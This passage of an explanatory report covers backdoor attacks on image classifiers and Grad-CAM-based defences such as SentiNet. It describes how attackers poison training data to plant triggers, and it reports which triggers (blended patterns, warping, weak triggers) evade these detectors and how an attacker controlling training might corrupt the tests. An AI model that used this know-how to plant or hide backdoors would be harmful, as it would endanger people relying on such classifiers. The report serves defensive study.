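# Grad-CAM Defences Against Neural Network Trojans, and Whether Attackers Can Manipulate the Heatmaps

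## Trojaned networks and defences that work at run time

A neural network trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a trained network that activates when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a sticker, a facial tattoo or a pair of glasses, and the hidden behaviour is usually to predict one wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Some defences check every image as it comes in. They compute a heatmap, which scores how much each region of the image contributed to the network's prediction, and then test or remove the highest-scoring region. The defences most relevant to this report compute the heatmap with a method called Grad-CAM.

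The standard example of a trojaned network comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues. They trained a traffic-sign network that recognises ordinary stop signs but labels a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. The Post-it is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output using weights, which are numbers set during training.

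A convolutional layer holds many small grids of weights, called filters. It slides each filter across its input and computes a number at every position, which is large where the input matches the filter. These numbers, laid out by position, form a feature map, so a layer with 256 filters, such as the last convolutional layer of the *BadNets* sign network, produces 256 feature maps. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and deeper layers respond to more complex ones such as the features of objects (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, 2022). A late feature map is much coarser than the image but keeps its layout, so a high value in the lower left still means that something in the lower left of the image matched the filter.

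After the last convolutional layer, the network combines the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The gradient of a score with respect to some quantity measures how much the score would change, relative to a slight change in that quantity. If raising one value in a feature map by 0.1 raises the "speed limit" score by 0.2, the gradient at that value is 2. Training relies on gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights. Grad-CAM uses gradients of a class score with respect to the last feature maps to estimate which parts of the picture the score depends on.

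### How a trojan gets in

Few users build a network entirely by themselves. Wang and colleagues list three openings this leaves for attackers: a third party may supply the training data, run the training on its own computers, or hand over a finished model. In each case the user receives millions of weights that nobody can read like source code, and has to judge the network by what it does.

Gu and colleagues examined the second case. In their scenario, a user specifies the network's structure, sends the training data to an outside trainer, and accepts the returned weights if the network's accuracy on held-out images reaches a set level. The dishonest trainer poisons the data by adding copies of training images that carry the trigger and a false label. The network learns to react to the trigger during training because doing so reduces its errors on the poisoned examples. The traffic-sign data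 contained 8,612 images in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), and they tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

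They also put a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger, and poisoning a tenth of the training set was enough to plant the trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, cites attacks in other settings that succeeded with 0.005% of the data poisoned. Retraining does not reliably remove a trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a trojaned US sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger sticker. A network without a trojan, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 percentage points when the sticker was added.

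An attacker can also trojan a network without using its original training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who downloads a published model, retrains part of it on artificial images, and republishes it. The attack computes a trigger pattern that strongly excites certain neurons already in the network, rather than using a sticker the attacker chose. The retraining then ties those neurons to the target class. For a face-recognition network, the trigger was a semi-transparent stamp over 7% of the picture. The altered network lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on its original data. It identified 95.5% of stamped faces from that data, and every stamped face from an outside collection, as the person the attacker had picked. The attack took from under two hours to under four days on a single laptop, depending on the network.

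Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not been found outside laboratories, although they have run their detectors on models from public repositories. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The incidents it lists, such as mass emailing to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them.

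### Why an accuracy test misses it

Two numbers describe a trojaned classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images, with no trigger, that it labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images, from classes other than the target, that it assigns to the target class. (A speed-limit sign with a sticker on it does not count, since "speed limit" is the right answer for it anyway.) Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, write the attacker's ideal as two conditions. Let *f* be the trojaned network, *x* an image with true label *y*, *A*(*x*) the same image with the trigger added, and *t* the target class. Then

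*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*A*(*x*)) = *t*, for every image *x*.

An accuracy test measures only the left-hand condition. The held-out images contain no triggers, so the result would be the same whether or not the right-hand condition held. With the single-pixel trigger, the digit networks of Gu and colleagues had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67% on clean images, compared with 0.5% for a network without a trojan, but they gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. A defender could add triggers to the test images, but would have to guess the right one from an unlimited number of shapes, colours and objects.

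The trojans in the sign networks were easier to detect than the networks' overall accuracy suggests. The network with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate on clean speed-limit signs than the untrojaned network. A user who had an untrojaned network for comparison and checked accuracy class by class could have noticed the gap, but would not have known its cause. Reese and colleagues describe this as a persistent problem in their programme, because a network that consistently gets one class wrong may be trojaned or just badly trained.

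### Inspecting the model or checking each input

An offline defence examines the finished model before anyone uses it. *Neural Cleanse* is the usual reference point. It reconstructs possible triggers from the network by searching for a pattern that reliably changes the network's answers. TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, concentrated on offline detection and built 19,264 models to test it on, roughly half of them trojaned. Its teams either looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works less well on large networks, or searched for the trigger, which is slow but was arguably the most successful approach. Untrojaned models also complicated detection, because some had learned shortcuts from their training data that work much like a trigger.

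Even if the inspection finds a trojan, Reese and colleagues consider removing it without harming the network an unsolved problem. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, simply pruning suspect weights left the attack succeeding 24% of the time and cut accuracy to 51% on networks that had never contained a trojan.

A run-time defence leaves the model as it is and examines or alters each input during use. In the same TrojAI test, a detector that read the network's internal activations and rejected suspicious images let 20% of attacks through and kept accuracy on the trojan-free networks at 91%. The comparison with pruning somewhat favours the detector, because pruning is a weak baseline and the detector was trained on many known trojaned models. Still, there is reason to expect detection to be easier at run time, because the trigger is present in the image during an attack, whereas an offline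 defender must search for a trigger that could look like anything. Run-time checks require extra computation on every image and risk false alarms on clean ones. Reese and colleagues recommend combining run-time filtering with other protections, including checks on where data and models came from.

Some run-time defences only have to detect a trigger, while others have to recover the correct answer from an image that contains one, which is harder. Detection is enough for a face-recognition lock, which can refuse a suspicious image and ask for a key card. A self-driving car approaching a junction still has to read the sign. Doan and colleagues built their defence for cases like this, where the system has to act in time and often cannot discard the input. Their defence removes the suspect region, repaints it and classifies the repaired image.

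### Three kinds of attacker

How much a defence is worth depends on what the attacker controls. For heatmap defences there are three cases to keep apart.

A patch attacker can print any pattern on a small region of the scene, such as part of a signpost, but cannot alter the network, the camera or the rest of the picture. Such an attacker can fool even a network without a trojan by using an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to push the network towards a chosen label. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), a defence that looks for malicious regions in an image, groups adversarial patches with trojan triggers. Both are localised, meaning that they fill one small connected area, and universal, meaning that the same object works on many different images.

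A whole-image attacker can change every pixel, for instance by uploading a file instead of standing in front of a camera. The changes may be too faint for a person to see. NIST's taxonomy puts both this attacker and the patch attacker under control of testing data. The difference between them is large for heatmaps, because a whole-image attacker can try to influence the map far from any trigger.

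An attacker who interferes with training changes the network itself. NIST distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model's parameters. A person who slips a few images into a public dataset has far less power than a company that returns finished weights. Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. Such an attacker decides how the network reacts to the trigger and can also try to control what a heatmap of that reaction looks like.

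An attack can combine these roles. NIST points out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, because a backdoor attack requires planting the trojan and later showing the network the trigger. In the stop-sign case, the attacker has full control during training, but on the road they can only use a sticker. Whatever they control, any of these attackers may or may not know which defence is running. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it is called an adaptive attacker.

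### Why a trigger should stand out

The Post-it, a small yellow square, has to outweigh the red octagon and its lettering, which are still in view and are enough to make the trojaned network answer "stop" on clean images. It has to do so on stop signs at any distance and in any light, so its effect cannot depend on the rest of the picture. Chou and colleagues base their defence on the idea that any object that changes the answer on many different images must consist of features with a very strong effect on the prediction. Doan and colleagues similarly argue that the bias a trojan creates in a network will inevitably leak information about where the trigger is. If so, a map of the regions behind the "speed limit" prediction should highlight the sticker.

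Some direct evidence for this comes from inside the networks. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one of their sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present, and Grad-CAM takes its feature maps from that layer. Reese and colleagues also report that trojaned models give triggers disproportionate importance in maps of this general type, but they warn that the effect may be unclear in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. The *BadNets* sign network is an object detector, so the field's standard example may not be the easiest case for these defences.

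The argument also assumes that the trigger sits in one place and that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what determined the prediction. The first assumption fails if the trigger is a faint pattern blended across the entire image, which can also activate a trojan but leaves no single region to highlight. The second could fail because the trigger's effect is on the network's output, while the heatmap is calculated separately from the network's internals, using weights that an attacker who controls training may have chosen.

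## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) estimates which regions of an image raise a network's score for a given class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to explain the predictions of ordinary networks, with no attacker in mind. Defences against trojans use the same calculation, so they share its approximations.

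### From a class score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for a chosen class *c* and convolutional layer, usually the last one. The network processes the image, producing the layer's feature maps and a score for class *c*. Grad-CAM uses the raw score, not the probability.

The next step is to compute the gradient of that score with respect to every value in every feature map. VGG-16, a standard network that Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells in its last convolutional layer, which makes about 100,000 gradients. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map, leaving one weight per map:

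αₖᶜ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*ᶜ / ∂*F*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y*ᶜ is the score of class *c*, *F*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value in row *i* and column *j* of the *k*-th feature map, *Z* is the number of cells in a map (196 for VGG-16), and αₖᶜ is the weight of map *k* for class *c*. The superscript *c* is a label, not a power, and the two sums run over all rows and columns. Raising the values in a map would, on the whole, raise the class score if the map's weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative.

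Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

*H*ᶜ(*i*, *j*) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ *F*ₖ(*i*, *j*) )

*H*ᶜ is the heatmap for class *c*, the sum runs over all the feature maps, and ReLU(*v*) is *v* if *v* is positive and 0 otherwise. This heatmap has only as many cells as a feature map, so the last step enlarges it to the size of the image. It does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centres with a weighted average of the nearest cells' values.

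### A worked example

Suppose the layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], each written with its top row first. Their weights are 0.5 and −1.

| Cell | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2 | 0 |

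The heatmap is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Suppose the image is a stop sign with a sticker in the upper left, and *c* is "speed limit". The first map responds to the sticker and the second to some of the lettering in the lower right. The sticker counts 2 towards "speed limit" and the lettering counts 2 against it, but the lettering's cell in the heatmap is zero, like the two cells where neither feature appeared. A viewer can see where the evidence for "speed limit" is, but can't tell that there is equally strong evidence against it.

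Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. Keeping these values raised the error rate in an object localization test from 59.65% to 74.98%. The researchers could also show the dropped regions by flipping the sign of the gradients. In the example, this changes the weights to −0.5 and 1 and the heatmap to [[0, 0], [0, 2]].

Losing the negative values is mostly harmless for a trojan defence, since a trigger should be positive evidence for the target class. But a trigger could also work partly by lowering the score of the correct class, which a heatmap for the target class does not measure.

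The averaging step discards information too. The first map's weight of 0.5 could come from the gradients [[2, 0], [0, 0]] or from [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. In the second case, a slight change in the upper-left cell would not affect the score, yet the heatmap is the same and still peaks there. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that this averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that some networks, including the common ResNet family, average each feature map immediately after the last convolutional layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing in these networks, but it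 can in VGG-16, which has no such step.

### From heatmap to mask

A defence that tests or removes a region needs a boundary for it, so it makes a mask of the heatmap cells above a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the heatmap's maximum when they drew boxes around objects, and Chou and colleagues use the same figure in SentiNet. In the worked example the maximum is 2, so the threshold is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. Only the upper-left cell is above it, so the mask is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], where 1 marks a cell that is kept.

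Because the threshold depends on the maximum score, the mask tends to cover only the trigger when the trigger scores much higher than the rest of the image. If a trigger scores 2 and the face next to it scores 1, the threshold is 0.3 and the mask covers both. If the trigger scores 10, the threshold rises to 1.5 and the mask no longer includes the face. Chou and colleagues show an example of the first case, in which a face-recognition network's heatmap covered both the trigger and the original face.

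The threshold also controls how far the mask spreads. For example, a single cell in the middle of VGG-16's grid might have the maximum value, with zeros all around it. In an image 224 pixels wide, neighbouring cell centres are 16 pixels apart, and interpolation makes the value fall linearly from one centre to the next. The value reaches 15% of the maximum after 85% of that distance, so a 15% threshold gives a mask about 27 pixels across at its widest. A 50% threshold would give a mask 16 pixels across.

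No single setting of the sensitivity parameter is always correct. Doan and colleagues use values between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the task. They chose these values to remove as large a region as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%.

### Coarse cells and small triggers

VGG-16's 14-by-14 heatmap has 196 values for an image of 50,176 pixels. Enlarging the heatmap makes it look smoother but adds no detail, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also introduces artefacts. When Selvaraju and colleagues' method failed to highlight bicycles, they attributed the failure to the map's low resolution.

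Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb based on how many grid cells a target occupies, which is the share of the image it covers multiplied by the number of cells in the grid. A target narrower than one cell can fall between two cell centres, and the heatmap's peak then lands outside it whatever the weights are. They argue that a target should span about two cells in each direction, or four in total. On photographs and brain scans, they found that adding a finer layer began to help when targets were smaller than a threshold somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

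By this rule, some triggers in the literature are comfortably large and others are borderline. Liu and colleagues used a face-recognition stamp that covered 7% of the picture, or about 14 cells of a 14-by-14 grid. Doan and colleagues put a 32-by-32-pixel sticker on 224-by-224-pixel images of Belgian traffic signs. The sticker covers 2% of the image, which is four cells on VGG-16's grid but only one on the 7-by-7 grid of a standard ResNet-18, the type of network they used for that task.

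A misplaced peak is less of a problem for these defences than for a doctor looking for a tumour, because a mask that is too wide can still contain the whole trigger, though it also includes clean parts of the image.

Small regions can also receive small weights. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to different parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, the average gradients are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts fade from the heatmap. A small trigger therefore needs large gradients or strong activations to stand out, though it may well have them if it overrides the rest of the picture.

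### The choice of class and layer

The same image gives a different heatmap for each class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained one heatmap on the cat for "tiger cat" and another on the dog for "boxer". They then added faint noise that made VGG-16 assign a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" and less than one in a quadrillion to "tiger cat". The heatmap for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, so a plausible heatmap for a class is not evidence that the network predicted that class. Trojan defences normally compute the heatmap for the predicted class, which is the target class when an attack succeeds. If a defence instead computed the trojaned sign network's heatmap for "stop", it could highlight the octagon and miss the sticker.

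The choice of layer also affects the heatmap. Early layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but Domeniconi and colleagues describe the resulting heatmaps as noisier and less specific to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively less well at earlier layers of VGG-16. Combining layers can help, especially with small objects. In experiments by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, adding a finer layer to the deepest one raised the share of heatmaps that peaked on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only 1 point for the largest.

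The usual advice to use the end of the convolutional part can refer to more than one layer. Doan and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, while Chou and colleagues use the final pooling layer, which shrinks the feature maps. In VGG-16, this reduces the grid from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7. Results for one version of Grad-CAM may therefore not apply to another.

### Strength relative to the same image

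Users normally rescale a heatmap before displaying or thresholding it. Viering and colleagues, for example, divide each heatmap by its largest value, so the maximum becomes 1. This hides how strong the evidence was. The heatmaps [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0.002, 0], [0, 0]] differ by a factor of a thousand, but both become [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Thresholding at 15% of the maximum also hides this difference, because both heatmaps produce the same mask.

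As a result, any heatmap with at least one positive value has a spot at full strength, whether or not the image contains a trigger. A defender can use a hot spot to decide where to look, but needs a further test to establish whether the region is malicious.

The strength that scaling discards carries information. Selvaraju and colleagues used the unscaled maximum to decide whether a class the network had proposed was in the picture. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) found that heatmaps weakened as the network's confidence fell when they shared a common scale, but not when each was scaled separately. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one scale for a whole set of images, based on the 99th percentile of their values so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate. A defender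 with a collection of clean images could do the same, but Chou and colleagues and Doan and colleagues both use relative strength.

### Why defenders chose it

Chou and colleagues say they use Grad-CAM because it finds contiguous regions and works on a model without changing it. Unlike Grad-CAM, its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), only works on networks that average their feature maps just before the output. Other networks need altering and retraining first. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the altered VGG-16 misclassified 33.40% of images, compared with 30.38% for the original. A defender who has received a finished model, and perhaps has no training data, may not be able to retrain it.

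Grad-CAM is also fast enough to run on every input. The network has to process the image anyway, and the only large extra computation is one partial backward pass, which computes gradients from the class score back to the chosen layer. Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by testing its effect on the score, needs an extra run of the network for every map, or 512 for VGG-16.

Several other methods are just as cheap by the count of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, who list each of the following at one backward pass:

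- Input gradients, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by how much a slight change in it would change the class score.
- Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average with a weighted average of the positive gradients, so that small parts and repeated objects count for more.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), starts with the class score and shares it out backwards through the layers until every pixel has a portion.

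Grad-CAM has an advantage over input gradients because it produces smooth patches, which are easier to cut out and paste onto another image than scattered pixels. Input gradients give every pixel its own value, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the resulting maps as noisy. Grad-CAM's patches are smooth largely because its grid is so coarse, so the low resolution that blurs small triggers also makes the masks practical to use, at least on convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that rankings of heatmap methods on these networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

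## Detecting a trigger by pasting the highlighted region onto other images

Ordinary images produce hot spots too, so SentiNet, a defence by Chou and colleagues, also tests the highlighted region. It cuts the region out, pastes it onto other images, and counts how often the network gives those images the label it gave the original. A trigger that works on any image should produce that label on the other images too, but an ordinary feature usually should not. If a cat's ear is pasted onto a photograph of a bus, the network should usually still label it "bus".

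*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still uses SentiNet as its example of detection based on explanations, and describes the warning sign as a heatmap that concentrates sharply on the trigger. But SentiNet uses the heatmap only to choose a region to test, and detects the trigger by pasting that region onto other images.

### Finding a region to test

SentiNet starts with the network's prediction for the incoming image. The Grad-CAM mask for that class can cover the original face or road sign as well as the trigger, so SentiNet searches the image for other classes before it selects a region.

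To find other classes that may be in the image, SentiNet divides it into segments with selective search, an algorithm that follows edges and patterns and does not use a neural network. The classifier labels each segment separately, and SentiNet keeps the *k* labels with the highest confidence, excluding the whole image's label. Chou and colleagues advise setting *k* slightly above the number of classes in a typical image. They used *k* = 2 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that averages about 1.5 classes per image.

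SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM mask for the predicted class and subtracts from it the mask for each other label. Suppose a trigger in the lower right of a photograph makes a face-recognition network mistake one person for another. The mask for the wrong person might be [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which covers the face at the top of the picture and the trigger. If the mask for the right person is [[1, 1], [0, 0]], subtracting it leaves [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which covers only the trigger.

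The subtraction can also remove part of the trigger if the heatmap for another class overlaps it. SentiNet keeps the untrimmed mask as well as the trimmed ones, so with *k* = 2 it has three candidate regions.

### Separating influence from covering

SentiNet then pastes each region onto a set of clean images, 100 in most of the experiments. It counts the images that the network now assigns to *y*, the class the network predicted for the suspicious input. This count is *F*, for "fooled".

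A high count does not by itself show that a region is a trigger, because a large region hides most of any image it is pasted onto. If a toaster covers three quarters of a photograph of a dog, the result is, for most purposes, a photograph of a toaster, and a network that labels it as one is working properly.

SentiNet therefore makes a second measurement. It fills the same mask with an inert pattern, usually random noise, pastes that onto the clean images, and records the network's average confidence in its predictions:

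*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ conf(*x*ᵢ with noise in the masked region)

Here *N* is the number of clean images, *x*ᵢ is one of them, and conf is the probability the network gives to its top class. If the mask is small, the noise hides little and the network stays confident. If it is large, confidence drops. An attack should produce a high *F* and a high *C*, because a trigger overrules the rest of the picture without hiding it. Some invented figures show the pattern:

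| Region | *F*, out of 100 | *C* | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 95 | 0.9 | The region overrules objects that remain visible |
| Small harmless object | 3 | 0.9 | The region has little influence elsewhere |
| Large harmless object | 70 | 0.3 | The region hides the other objects |

SentiNet still needs a threshold for flagging an input. Chou and colleagues set it using only clean images, rather than training a classifier on clean and malicious regions, because a defender rarely has examples of a new attack. SentiNet runs the procedure on the clean images and plots *F* against *C* for each. It then splits the plot into intervals, takes the most extreme point in each, and fits a curve through these points. Some clean points will still lie beyond the curve, and their distances from it set a tolerance. SentiNet flags an input if its point lies beyond the curve by more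 than this tolerance.

The rule requires no knowledge of the trigger and works the same way for trojans and adversarial patches. It depends on the clean images resembling those the camera will later capture. Doan and colleagues list labelled data among SentiNet's requirements, but the published pseudocode only compares the network's predictions with one another and never uses the clean images' true labels.

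An attacker who controls training could try to teach the network to react to the inert pattern, which would corrupt the second measurement. The defender can respond by choosing the pattern after receiving the network and checking that the network ignores it. On the trojaned face network, Chou and colleagues obtained almost the same results with a checkerboard as with noise.

### Results in the original experiments

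Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two trojaned networks that other researchers had published and on one ordinary network attacked with adversarial patches. They calculated detection rates using only the attacks that fooled the network.

| Setting | Successful attacks | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face network, noise as inert pattern | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
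| Trojaned face network, checkerboard | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| Trojaned road-sign detector | 134 of 145 | 114 (85%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| Adversarial patch | 338 of 400 | 333 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | 369 of 400 | 368 (99.7%) | 4.8% |
| Printed patch on video | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% of 610 frames |

Liu and colleagues had trojaned the face network by retraining a published model. Chou and colleagues put its square trigger in the bottom-right corner of 400 photographs, and the network identified the person in 368 of them as the target, "A.J. Buckley". SentiNet missed three of these. On a plot of *F* against *C*, the triggered photographs formed a tight group far from nearly all the clean ones.

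The road-sign detector came from Gu and colleagues. Its trigger was a yellow flower placed just below the word "stop", and the target class in this test was a warning sign. SentiNet missed 20 of the 134 successful attacks and flagged about one clean stop sign in eight.

Chou and colleagues confuse the two kinds of error in their text. For both the faces and the signs, they use "false negatives", the term for missed attacks, for clean images that the detector flagged. Their table correctly lists these images as false positives. For the signs, the text also gives the rate of flagged clean images as 14.8%, although 19 of 145 is 13.1%. The table has 13.1% for false positives and 14.8% for false negatives, which fits the 20 missed attacks. The text and table also differ slightly on the two-patch test. The text reports 368 detections out of 369, but the table gives a rate of 99.2%, which would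 be 366.

SentiNet's headline averages are a 96.22% detection rate and a 95.36% rate of correctly passing clean images. They count the face network twice, once for each inert pattern, and leave out the printed patch. They also combine a setting in which SentiNet almost never failed with one in which it failed regularly, so they don't predict its performance on any particular network.

Chou and colleagues published a shorter version at a workshop in 2020, which focuses on adversarial patches and refers readers to the longer manuscript for the trojan results.

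### Why the road signs were harder

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to coarse heatmaps. In their implementation, Grad-CAM used a 12-by-12 grid for the sign detector and a 16-by-16 grid for the face network. Both grids come from an added region-pooling layer, so they differ from the 7-by-7 grid at the end of a standard VGG-16. With larger cells, the mask is more likely to include parts of the picture unrelated to the trigger.

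This would lower both measurements and move an attack towards the clean side of the boundary. A mask that extends beyond the flower includes part of the stop sign, so the region SentiNet pastes onto other images contains evidence for two classes, and *F* falls. When SentiNet fills the larger mask with noise, it also hides more of each test image, so *C* falls too. In the plot for this experiment, clean and triggered signs were scattered widely and crossed the boundary in both directions.

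The explanation is plausible, but Chou and colleagues did not test it with a finer grid, and the difference between 144 and 256 cells is not very large. The design of the experiment may also have contributed. They cropped each picture to the sign, so pasting a piece of a real stop sign onto another sign could easily make the network classify it as a stop sign. Gu and colleagues' network also distinguishes only three kinds of sign. The pseudocode for *F* does not exclude test images that already belonged to class *y*, so in a test set balanced across three classes, about a third of the images could count as fooled even if the pasted region had no effect. This would narrow the gap between the number of images fooled by a harmless region and the number fooled by a malicious one.

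### Adversarial patches and a printed patch

The ordinary network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The attack used a published adversarial patch that makes such networks classify images as toasters. The patch covered about a quarter of each image, at a random position. Adding a second patch made the attack succeed more often but also made detection slightly easier. Grad-CAM highlighted both patches in 97.4% of cases, which is some evidence that the method can handle a trigger in two separate pieces.

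For a physical test, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana, alone and next to a printed copy of the patch. Without SentiNet, the network recognised the banana in all 610 clean frames and misclassified all 541 frames with the patch. SentiNet detected the patch in about 507 of those 541 frames and raised a false alarm on about 60 of the clean ones. A majority vote over every ten frames eliminated both the missed patches and the false alarms.

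Voting across frames helps when errors are scattered, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a defence that fails at one camera angle could fail for ten frames in a row. The test also used only one banana and one patch, which is a small sample. Both error rates were still higher than in the digital version of the same attack, which suggests that results on digitally pasted triggers overstate how well the defence works against physical ones.

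### Tests by other researchers

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports a test of SentiNet in a different role, finding the poisoned images in a training set. The networks were ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or on German traffic signs. SentiNet flagged 5% of the clean images throughout. Its detection rates, averaged over three runs, depended heavily on the kind of trigger:

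| Trigger | CIFAR10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, as in *BadNets* | 100% | 100% |
| Patch computed from the network, as in Liu and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| Patch that does not always come with the target label in training | 94.4% | 100% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 2.2% | 42.2% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A detection rate of about 2% is worse than chance at this setting, since flagging 5% of all images at random would catch 5% of the poisoned ones. Results were just as uneven when a network was retrained on the filtered data. On CIFAR10, filtering cut the success rate of the *BadNets* patch from 100% to 0.7%, but that of the blended pattern only from 93.5% to 90.7%. Chou and colleagues did not set out to detect triggers that fill the image, so these failures confirm the defence's stated scope, but a defender who does not know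 the trigger can't know whether it is within that scope.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* also argues that SentiNet becomes less effective when an attacker makes the trigger less dominant by keeping the true labels on some triggered training images. The results only partly support this. SentiNet did well against one such attack, the patch in the third row of the table. Against another, its detection rate was 100% on CIFAR10 but averaged 22.1% on the traffic signs, varying widely between runs.

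Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested SentiNet against a trojan hidden in a visual prompt rather than in the network's weights. A visual prompt is a fixed pattern, here a border of pixels, that a user adds to every image to adapt a ready-made network to a new task. An attacker who supplies the border can design it so that the network reacts to a trigger in images that have the border. The test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each of four networks.

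| Network | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| ResNeXt trained on Instagram images | 1.0% | 11.3% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 9.1% |

CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, was the most accurate of the four on ordinary images and by far the hardest to protect. Huang and colleagues examined the triggered images that SentiNet had accepted and found that, in all of them, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. This suggests that the pasting test works when it receives the right region, and that SentiNet misses triggers because the heatmap is inaccurate.

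They ran the same comparison with STRIP, a detector that doesn't use a heatmap. It blends whole images together and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. STRIP missed at most 1.35% of triggered images and flagged at most 3.65% of clean ones.

Both detectors rely on the trigger being powerful, but an attacker who needs to get past a camera only once may accept a weaker one. In a further test on ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues used a trigger that succeeded only 61.56% of the time. SentiNet missed 37.1% of triggered images and STRIP missed 87.2%. Chou and colleagues had already noted that stronger attacks are easier for SentiNet to detect.

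### What the error rates mean when attacks are rare

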